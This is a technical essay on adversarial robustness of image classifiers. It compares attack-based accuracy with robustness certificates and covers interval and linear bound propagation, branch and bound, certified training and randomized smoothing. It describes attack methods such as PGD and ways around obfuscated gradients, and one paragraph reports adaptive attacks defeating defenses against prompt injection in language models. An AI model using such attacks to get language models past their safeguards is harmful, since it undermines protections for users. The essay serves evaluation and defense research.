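# How far certified robustness removes the defender's choice of attack

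## What a robustness claim says and how the choice of attack changes it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Research on it grew in the 2010s, after several groups found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to see could make an image classifier fail. Many papers have since proposed defenses. One way to show that a defense works is to attack the defended model and count how often it still answers correctly. Another is to prove, for each input, that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's output. Researchers call such a proof a robustness certificate.

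Certificates appeal to people who have seen attack-based evidence fail. Researchers who test a defense with attacks they chose themselves can make it look strong by choosing weak ones, often unintentionally, whereas a proof covers every attack at once. But certifying a defense also involves choices, and how much freedom the proof removes depends on them. Understanding what changes when a proof replaces an attack requires an exact statement of the robustness claim.

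### The claim

Take a classifier f that assigns an image x to one of several classes, and let y be the right class. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to x and that f gets wrong or, in some papers, only assigns to a different class from x. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, use the second definition and write the condition as d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where d is a measure of distance and ε a small positive number. Accuracy figures usually follow the first definition, so an image that the model gets wrong unaltered counts as a failure.

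For images, the distance is usually a norm of the change δ = x′ − x. An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so δ also has d coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is common in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It lets an attacker shift every colour value at once, each by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An ℓ2 radius limits the overall length instead, so the attacker can make large changes to a few coordinates or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8.

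The norm and the radius ε fix the perturbation set of an input, B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}, which contains every changed version the attacker may submit. This set is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to assume that the attacker knows the defense completely, because nobody can count on keeping an algorithm secret. An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. For example, if a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, finding a longer change that causes an error shows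 something useful about the model but does not refute the claim.

True robust accuracy can now be written down. It is the share of test inputs (x, y) for which

f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

Everything difficult about the subject comes from the word "every".

### Why an attack can only disprove it

Nobody can check the condition by trying every image in the set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, one photograph has as many as 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. Researchers therefore search for failures, and they call the search procedure an attack.

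If the search finds an x′ in B(x) that the model misclassifies, the model is not robust at x, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on x′. If the search finds nothing, either no such x′ exists or the search missed it, and the result looks the same in both cases. Attack accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attack, therefore includes all the truly robust inputs plus those for which the search missed an existing x′. This makes it an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

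In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe accuracy under a given attack as a tractable stand-in for the quantity people care about, and warn that developers may end up with models that do well only on the stand-in. They used gradient-free search methods as attacks and reduced the accuracy of several recent defenses to near zero.

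### What the author of an attack decides

Most attacks on image classifiers climb a slope. The attacker starts from x, or from a random point near it, and picks a loss function, a number meant to grow as the model gets closer to a mistake. The attacker then computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a step of size α that way, moves the result back into B(x) if it has left the set, and repeats:

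xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α·g),

where g is the uphill direction and Proj_B the move back into the set. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, the most widely used attack of its kind. An author who runs it has to settle the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts from fresh random points. Before that comes the decision to use PGD at all, and after it the question of whether to rework the attack for the defense at hand.

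These decisions can change a model's measured accuracy by almost 90 percentage points. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack and reports each attack's results separately on 49 deterministic models from then-recent papers. One CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 89.48% against a gradient attack that used cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Against a similar attack that used a different loss and targeted particular wrong classes, its accuracy was 0.00%, whereas the model's original paper had reported 31.4%.

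Croce and Hein explain how such gaps can arise. When a model is extremely confident in its answer, the slope of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and an attack that relies on the slope can't make progress. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant causes this without changing any predictions. When Croce and Hein divided another CIFAR-10 model's scores by a constant, an attack that had been useless gave a far more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

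These are extreme cases. Across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, accuracy under the best standard version of PGD averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a common alternative loss. Using cross-entropy, the weaker loss, therefore adds about four points to a typical model's measured accuracy, but it accounts for nearly all of an unusual model's. A reader of a single paper cannot tell which kind of model it describes.

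Psychologists ran into a similar problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data sharply raises the rate at which researchers find effects that do not exist. Simmons and colleagues called the decisions involved, such as when to stop collecting data and which observations to exclude, "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with no real effect and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and gave the simulated researcher four common freedoms, which were to choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. At least one analysis was significant in 60.7% of the samples. They blamed ambiguity and the wish for a result, not malice, and proposed disclosure as the remedy. The same mechanism applies very well to attacks, but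 disclosure is only partly a remedy there, because a full description of a weak attack doesn't show readers what a better attack would have found.

### The record of broken defenses

By 2018 there was already a history of defenses that failed soon after publication. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) begins its account with an early study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. The best-known audit followed, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It examined nine defenses from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Some feature of the defense, such as a step with no usable derivative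 or a random transformation of the input, left gradient attacks without a good direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed.

The repairs were fairly simple. Where a component had no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the model forward as normal but replaced that component with a smooth substitute when they computed the gradient. Where the defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. With these and one further technique, they completely circumvented six of the seven defenses, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly circumvented the seventh. They left out two defenses with provable claims.

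One of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients was adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It held up well in later tests. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% accuracy under attack on a CIFAR-10 model of this type, compared with the 47.04% originally reported. The original figure was roughly right, but the evidence for that came only after publication, when other people tried and failed to lower it much further.

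In response to the criticism, researchers began testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defenses from the main conferences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their own developers, and circumvented every one. For most of them, accuracy fell to that of a baseline model. This result does not estimate how often defenses fail in general, because the team chose papers that each illustrated a distinct idea, but they fixed the list before they knew the results and published every case. They needed no new tools, since better attacks were already available in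 the literature. The developers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense without asking how to change it for their own.

Croce and Hein's survey from the same year supports the same conclusion with more models. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts.

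Requiring one fixed attack stops authors from choosing the attack, but they still design the defense, and a design on which the standard attack happens to fail will score well whether or not it is robust. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune, as a minimum test for new defenses, though they did not present it as the strongest attack possible. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses they studied, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) supports their view. It concerns defenses that give the classifier extra "dummy" output classes. AutoAttack searches for any output other than the correct class, and a dummy class is the easiest one to reach. The search ends there even though reaching it does not defeat the defense, so the measured robustness is far too high.

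The pattern also appears in newer areas. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses meant to stop language models from obeying harmful or injected instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar result for defenses meant to prevent attackers from reconstructing training data. Simple adaptive changes to the attack recovered substantially more private information from most of these defenses.

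### A bound from the other side

A certificate addresses the words "for every x′ in B(x)" directly. A certifier is a procedure that takes the model, an input and a radius, and either proves that the prediction is constant over the perturbation set or declines to issue a certificate. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose prediction some permitted change can alter. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certifier succeeds. With a sound certifier, each of these inputs is truly robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. Putting the two bounds together gives

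certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy,

provided that all three refer to the same model, test inputs, norm and radius. Researchers in the field use the ordering routinely. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack and notes that the second can never be the lower of the two. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses it as a check, since an attack accuracy below the certified figure would prove that something had gone wrong with the certificates.

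To see how the bounds behave, suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The model classifies 900 of them correctly, and 500 of those are truly robust, though nobody involved knows this. For each of the other 400, the perturbation set contains a change that makes the model misclassify the image. The 100 images that the model gets wrong from the start count as failures throughout.

| Method | What it achieves | Published figure | Error against the true 50% |
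|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | breaks 100 of the 900 | 80% | 30 points too high |
| Strong attack | breaks 370 of the 900 | 53% | 3 points too high |
| Loose certifier | proves 300 robust | 30% | 20 points too low |
| Tight certifier | proves 450 robust | 45% | 5 points too low |

The author with the weak attack reported 80%, and another month of attacking the model can only lower that figure, possibly to 53%. The author with the loose certifier reported 30%, and another month spent on a tighter proof could raise it to 45%. Poor work on an attack therefore improves the published result, while poor work on a sound certifier worsens it. This is the main reason to prefer certificates as evidence, even where the certified figure is the less accurate of the two, because readers don't have to wonder whether a lack of effort inflated it.

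However, certified accuracy can badly understate a model's robustness. In the example, the loose certifier declines to certify 200 images that no permitted change could cause the model to misclassify. As Cohen and colleagues note, a conservative certifier may do this, so a low certified accuracy is not evidence that a model is fragile. Only a complete certifier, which decides every case if given enough time, would arrive at 50%.

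Sometimes the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested a model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that its developers had trained specifically so that they could certify it. The developers had verified 93.32% of the test images as robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%. Assuming the verification is correct, the true robust accuracy must lie within that gap of 0.64 points. The original paper had reported 96.38%, more than two points above the highest possible value. Even without AutoAttack, a careful reader could have seen from the verified figure that the true robust accuracy might be as low as 93.32%.

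All of this depends on the certificates being sound. If some are invalid, certified accuracy can exceed the true robust accuracy, and a careless author can again report a better result than a careful one. Methods also differ in the guarantee they offer. Bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer of a network can take, aims to prove robustness outright, whereas randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, gives a guarantee with a small stated probability of error.

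Even a sound certifier verifies only the property the author specifies. If the author halves the radius, that property becomes weaker, and true robust accuracy can only stay the same or rise. The published figure may therefore improve even though no attack is involved and every certificate is valid. What else does the author choose, and how much can each choice change the result?

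## Certifying with bound propagation

The method of proof determines some of these choices. The most widely used deterministic method for ℓ∞ changes is bound propagation. The certifier starts with the range of values each input coordinate may take and computes the resulting ranges for the network's first layer. It continues layer by layer until it has a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that decides the classification.

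That quantity is the margin. A classifier gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest one. Write s_y for the score of the correct class and sᵢ for the score of some other class. On an altered input x′, the margin between them is

mᵢ(x′) = s_y(x′) − sᵢ(x′),

and the model classifies x′ correctly when every margin is positive. To certify an input, the certifier must find, for each margin, a positive number that the margin never falls below anywhere in B(x). On CIFAR-10 there are nine margins per photograph.

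Knowing the exact minimum of each margin would settle every case, but computing it is NP-complete. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that the worst-case running time of verification grows exponentially with network size. Certifiers therefore rely on lower bounds that are faster to compute, and they differ in how far those bounds lie below the true minimum.

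### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, is the cheapest method. It stores two numbers for each unit in the network, a lowest and a highest possible value. Most of the networks in this literature alternate between linear layers, z = Wx + b, and a function called the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. For a linear layer, the certifier separates the weights W into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻. The output is lowest when inputs with positive weights are low and inputs with negative weights are high. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the resulting rules:

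z_low = W⁺x_low + W⁻x_high + b

z_high = W⁺x_high + W⁻x_low + b

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the certifier applies it to both ends of the interval and gets ReLU(z_low) and ReLU(z_high).

A network small enough to check by hand shows what these rules lose. It has two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁), and its margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.3. At the input (1, 0) both units equal 1, so the margin is 0.3. An attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, where ε is less than a half. The interval calculation then runs as follows:

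- x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ lies between −ε and ε.
- x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 − 2ε, and so is the first unit.
- The second unit is at most 1 + ε.
- The margin is at least (1 − 2ε) − (1 + ε) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 3ε.

This bound is positive only when ε is below 0.1. The calculation set x₁ to its lowest value in the first unit and its highest in the second, and no actual input does both. Interval bounds also lose information at a ReLU whose input may be negative or positive. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the interval keeps only the two endpoints and discards the relation between the unit's input and output. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, cites findings that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with network depth.

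### Linear bounds

A certifier can avoid much of this loss by storing a linear formula for each unit instead of two numbers. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. It needs a range [l, u] for the input z of every ReLU, which it can get from intervals. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns z itself, and if u is at most zero, it returns 0. Both cases are exact. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning that permitted changes can switch it on or off, and the certifier encloses it between two straight lines:

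αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The certifier then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. It writes each z in terms of the previous layer and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. This gives the bound m(x′) ≥ a·x′ + c, and the smallest value of the right-hand side over an ℓ∞ ball is a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

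In the example both ReLUs stay positive, so the certifier can replace them with x₁ + x₂ and x₁. The margin becomes (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ + 0.3 = x₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.3 − ε. Because x₁ cancels, the certifier now succeeds for every ε below 0.3, which triples the certified radius for the same network and input. No method could do better, since at ε = 0.3 the attacker can reduce the margin to zero by setting x₂ to −0.3.

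Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, α-CROWN is slower than using linear bounds with fixed slopes, but it gives the tightest bounds among methods that do not split the problem into cases.

### Branch and bound

Linear bounds were exact in the example because neither ReLU was unstable. Suppose instead that the input is (0.14, 0) and ε is 0.28. Now x₁ ranges from −0.14 to 0.42 and x₁ + x₂ from −0.42 to 0.70, so each ReLU may be on or off. The network is still robust because the margin never falls below 0.02. But intervals give a lower bound of −0.12 on the margin, and linear bounds with the best possible slope give −0.015, so neither method can certify the network at this input.

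Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting an unstable ReLU into its two states. If x₁ is negative, the second unit is 0 and the first is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.3. If x₁ is positive, the second unit equals x₁ and the first is at least x₁ + x₂, so the margin is at least x₂ + 0.3, which cannot fall below 0.02. Both bounds are positive and the two cases cover the whole perturbation set, so the input is provably robust. In a larger network, many cases remain undecided after one split, and the certifier keeps splitting them until it proves every case, finds an input that the model misclassifies, or runs out of time.

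All three methods are sound, assuming exact arithmetic and correct code. Intervals and linear bounds are incomplete, because they can fail to certify an input on which the network is robust, and running them longer doesn't help. Branch and bound is complete, but only in the sense that it would decide every input given enough time. In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases to check, so researchers set a time limit per image and count undecided images as not certified.

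The strongest tools combine the methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN placed first that year. It computes linear bounds on graphics processors, tunes their slopes, and includes the conditions from each split when computing the bounds. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property to prove and a timeout, which reflects how much the outcome depends on the time allowed.

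### Training a network that a certifier can handle

Even these tools fail on most networks that weren't trained to be certifiable. Mao and colleagues ran a branch-and-bound certifier on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images at either ℓ∞ radius they tested, 2/255 or 8/255. The same networks kept about 72% accuracy under strong attacks at the smaller radius, so many of those images may well be robust, but the certifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

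Certified training produces networks for which the proof is easier. Ideally the developer would minimise the worst-case loss, the largest value that the training loss takes anywhere in B(x). Computing that is as hard as computing the minimum margin, so training methods use a substitute. An attack such as PGD finds one bad input, and the loss there can't exceed the worst case. If the developer instead inserts a certifier's lower bounds on the margins into the loss, the result can't be less than the worst case. This gives

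loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from certified bounds.

Training with IBP minimises the right-hand side, an upper bound on the worst-case loss computed with intervals. CROWN-IBP minimises a tighter upper bound, computed with intervals for the hidden layers and a linear calculation back from the output. Training with interval bounds has generally produced the best networks, even though these bounds are the loosest. De Palma attributes this to the interval loss being relatively smooth, which makes it easier to minimise.

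Training on such an upper bound constrains the network heavily and lowers its ordinary accuracy. SABR loosens the constraint by first running an attack to find an input with high loss, then applying intervals only to a small box around that input. In the settings that Mao and colleagues found best, the box's radius was a tenth of the training radius for 2/255 and seven tenths for 8/255. The resulting loss is an upper bound for the small box only. If the worst input lies elsewhere in B(x), the loss may be below the true worst case, which is why Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos call it unsound in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

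MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. Since the attack loss is below the worst-case loss and the interval loss is above it, the average may be either too low or too high. Mao and colleagues gave the interval loss a weight of 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so at the small radius the method is close to ordinary adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* departs further from a formal bound. It replaces the attack loss with a comparison between the network's output on an attacked image and the output of a separate, adversarially trained teacher network on the clean image.

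An unsound training loss does not invalidate the final claim, because a sound certifier checks the finished network over the full perturbation set. The proof does not depend on how the developer arrived at the weights. If the training loss was a poor guide to the worst case, the certifier will verify fewer images, and the author will report a lower certified accuracy.

Training makes certification feasible partly by leaving few unstable ReLUs, the ones a verifier may have to split. At radius 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimated that 0.97% to 1.26% of the ReLUs in an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network were unstable, compared with 1.53% to 3.42% in one trained with MTL-IBP. The MTL-IBP network is more accurate but harder to certify. It took about 10 hours to train and about 75 hours to certify.

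### Lipschitz bounds

Another deterministic method limits how fast a network's outputs can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if changing every input coordinate by at most ε changes each score by at most ε. The correct score can then fall by ε while another rises by ε, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2ε. An input is therefore certifiably robust if its smallest margin exceeds 2ε, which the certifier checks by running the network once.

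The developer has to build the limit into the architecture. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. A later design called SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), reached certified accuracies of 56.94% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, reports that adding computer-generated images to the training data has raised certified accuracy by up to eight points.

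### What the author chooses

An author who uses branch and bound chooses the certifier, the timeout, the rule for picking which ReLU to split, and the network's architecture. The first three don't affect the network or its true robust accuracy, so with a sound certifier they can leave certified accuracy below true robust accuracy but never above it. The author can even run five sound certifiers and publish the best result, which brings the published figure closer to true robust accuracy.

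The certifier can matter enormously. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255 in three ways, with these results in per cent:

| Training method | Intervals | CROWN-IBP as certifier | Branch and bound | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
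| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 0.62% or 64.41% depending on the certifier, and both figures are valid lower bounds. The choice between two mature branch-and-bound programs hardly matters. When Mao and colleagues ran two of them on the same 10,000 images at this radius, 6,436 images were certified by both programs and only 15 by just one.

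Timeouts have had less effect in recent tests. Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and still found that the same networks had the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. For the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. The attack accuracies in the table also limit what extra time could achieve. For the MTL-IBP network, 328 images had been neither proved robust by the certifier nor broken by an attack, so even unlimited time could raise certified accuracy by at most 3.28 points.

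The splitting rule mostly affects how much a certifier can finish before the timeout. In the example with input (0.14, 0), splitting the second unit was enough to certify the input. If the certifier had split the first unit instead, the bound for the case where x₁ + x₂ is positive would still have been −0.015, and it would have needed another split. If time had run out before then, the input would have gone uncertified even though a valid certificate existed.

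Architecture differs because changing it also changes the network's true robust accuracy. An author can raise the certified figure by choosing a better architecture, but the gain is real because the new network is provably robust on the test images counted as certified. The timeout can also affect how architectures compare. Kaulen and colleagues tested several network sizes with a limit of 300 seconds and found that a wide seven-layer network did very well, but they warned that the short limit may have favoured smaller networks.

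None of this makes a comparison between two methods reliable, because a lower bound on each of two numbers doesn't show which number is larger. With CROWN-IBP as the certifier, the IBP-trained network in the table beats the SABR network by almost 10 points, but with branch and bound it loses by more than seven. Even when both networks are evaluated with the same certifier, the comparison is unfair if that certifier is much looser on one of them.

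The problem is worse when the certifiers differ. Suppose an author certifies a SABR network with branch and bound and compares the result with a published figure for a CROWN-IBP network certified with intervals. SABR appears to lead by 13.7 points, but the lead falls to 6.5 when both networks are certified with branch and bound. Mao and colleagues say that papers in this field often quote earlier results obtained with a different certifier or time budget, and that uneven tuning distorts comparisons further. Readers can compare the baseline network's accuracy under attack with its certified accuracy. If the accuracy under attack is far higher, the baseline may be much better than the comparison suggests.

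### The cost of proof on CIFAR-10

Two recent benchmarks retrained the main methods and certified the resulting networks by branch and bound, with 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares some of their best certified networks with SortNet and EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
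|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 2/255 | 79.87 | 64.54 | not given |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 2/255 | 80.15 | 64.44 | not given |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| EDAC (Mao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 |
| IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 8/255 | 50.98 | 35.35 | not given |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 8/255 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
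| SortNet (2022) | 8/255 | not given | 40.39 | not given |
| EDAC (Mao and colleagues) | 8/255 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |

The certified figures from Kaulen and colleagues are somewhat flattering, because they followed the field's habit of tuning on the test images.

With ordinary training, the same architecture classifies 91.27% of unaltered test images correctly. Training for certificates lowers that accuracy by about 11 points at 2/255 and about 37 at 8/255. Adversarial training lowers it by only roughly 2 and 12 points, but provides an accuracy measured under attack and almost no certificates.

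At the larger radius, hardly any of the lost accuracy comes from weak proofs. The MTL-IBP network's true robust accuracy is between 35.41% and 36.02%, so a perfect certifier could add at most 0.61 points. The loss comes from training, which must produce a network simple enough to certify. Progress in training has been slow. In the results of Kaulen and colleagues, plain IBP certifies about as many images at 8/255 as the newer methods do, and SortNet's figure from 2022 is about five points higher than any of them.

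Defenses without certificates have improved with scale. *Lipschitz Thinking* puts the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images. Researchers usually report such records at 8/255, and if this one follows the convention, it is more than 30 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. Part of that gap reflects a much larger training effort, and part may exist because the attacks overestimate the model's robustness. Nobody knows how much each contributes, because these methods cannot yet certify a model of that kind.

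In practice, bound propagation also limits the author to the ℓ∞ norm. Intervals describe an ℓ∞ ball exactly because it is a box, but they can only enclose an ℓ2 ball in a larger box. Mao and colleagues note that work on randomized smoothing typically uses an ℓ2 radius of 1, and that a box containing a ball of that size would cover every possible image, making the bounds meaningless. Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing are more effective for ℓ2 changes.

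## Certifying with randomized smoothing

Bound propagation tries to certify a given network directly, so it fails on networks that weren't trained to be certified. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a different classifier, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The base network can have any size or design, and it can even be easy to attack on its own.

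### The smoothed classifier

The original network f is the base classifier. To add noise to an image, draw a random number for each of its colour values from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and add it to that value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give on such a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

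Papers usually scale colour values to run from 0 to 1, so noise at σ = 0.5 is severe. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise typically has a length of about 28, while the changes it protects against have lengths of around 1. An attacker who adds a change δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The cloud has standard deviation σ in every direction, so if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most of the votes can't change.

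### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that f gives its most likely class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A on every input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation one, that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of the mean, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The function grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the last fraction of a percent of agreement among the noisy copies adds a lot to the radius.

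Most papers use a simpler formula. All the classes other than A share the remaining probability, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), this gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is never larger than the radius from both probabilities. It gives nothing when p_A is a half or less. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.15, for instance, the formula with both probabilities certifies a radius of 0.46σ and the simple one certifies none. Cohen and colleagues saw little harm in this, because they found that the votes A does not get usually go almost entirely to one runner-up, and then the two formulas nearly agree. The simple formula also needs an estimate of only one probability. As Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain, an author who uses both must bound several dependent quantities at once and divide the permitted failure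 probability among them. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the plain way of dividing it makes the bounds noticeably looser.

### Why the proof needs no attack

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, and a fixed change δ. The only known fact about f is that it returns A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, so the proof considers the worst f consistent with that fact. Any such f divides image space into an A region and a B region, with the A region containing a share p_A of the noise distribution centred at x. The worst f is the one whose A region contains the smallest share of the distribution when the centre moves to x + δ.

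It is the one that gives A the points that lose the most weight in the move. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

and this depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points behind x lose weight and points far ahead gain it. The worst colouring therefore gives A everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and gives B everything beyond it. For A to hold a share p_A of the old cloud, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. The move brings the centre closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so A's share of the new cloud is

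Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. The share exceeds a half, and g still returns A, exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues justify the choice of worst colouring with an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

This argument doesn't require the defender to choose an attack or its settings. It takes the worst case over all base classifiers with the given p_A, and the result depends only on the length of δ, so it covers every change shorter than R. Obfuscated gradients can't improve the result, because the proof doesn't involve gradients, and knowing every parameter of f doesn't help the attacker.

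The theorem holds for any f, including one that behaves randomly, but p_A has to be a share of all the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, study systems that discard some copies before voting, such as those on which the network is not confident. If such a system discards nine copies in ten and one class wins nine tenths of the rest, it reports a probability of 0.9, but the proof supports only 0.09. In their one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the nearest input with a different answer is 0.1 away. The usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.19 when applied to the share among the surviving copies, which is too large. Using the probabilities measured over all copies gives exactly 0.1.

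### How tight the radius is

Two earlier analyses of smoothing gave smaller radii for the same probabilities. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R cannot be improved without more information about the base classifier. For any change δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B but gives a g(x + δ) that is no longer A. In the two-class case, that classifier is the half-space from the proof.

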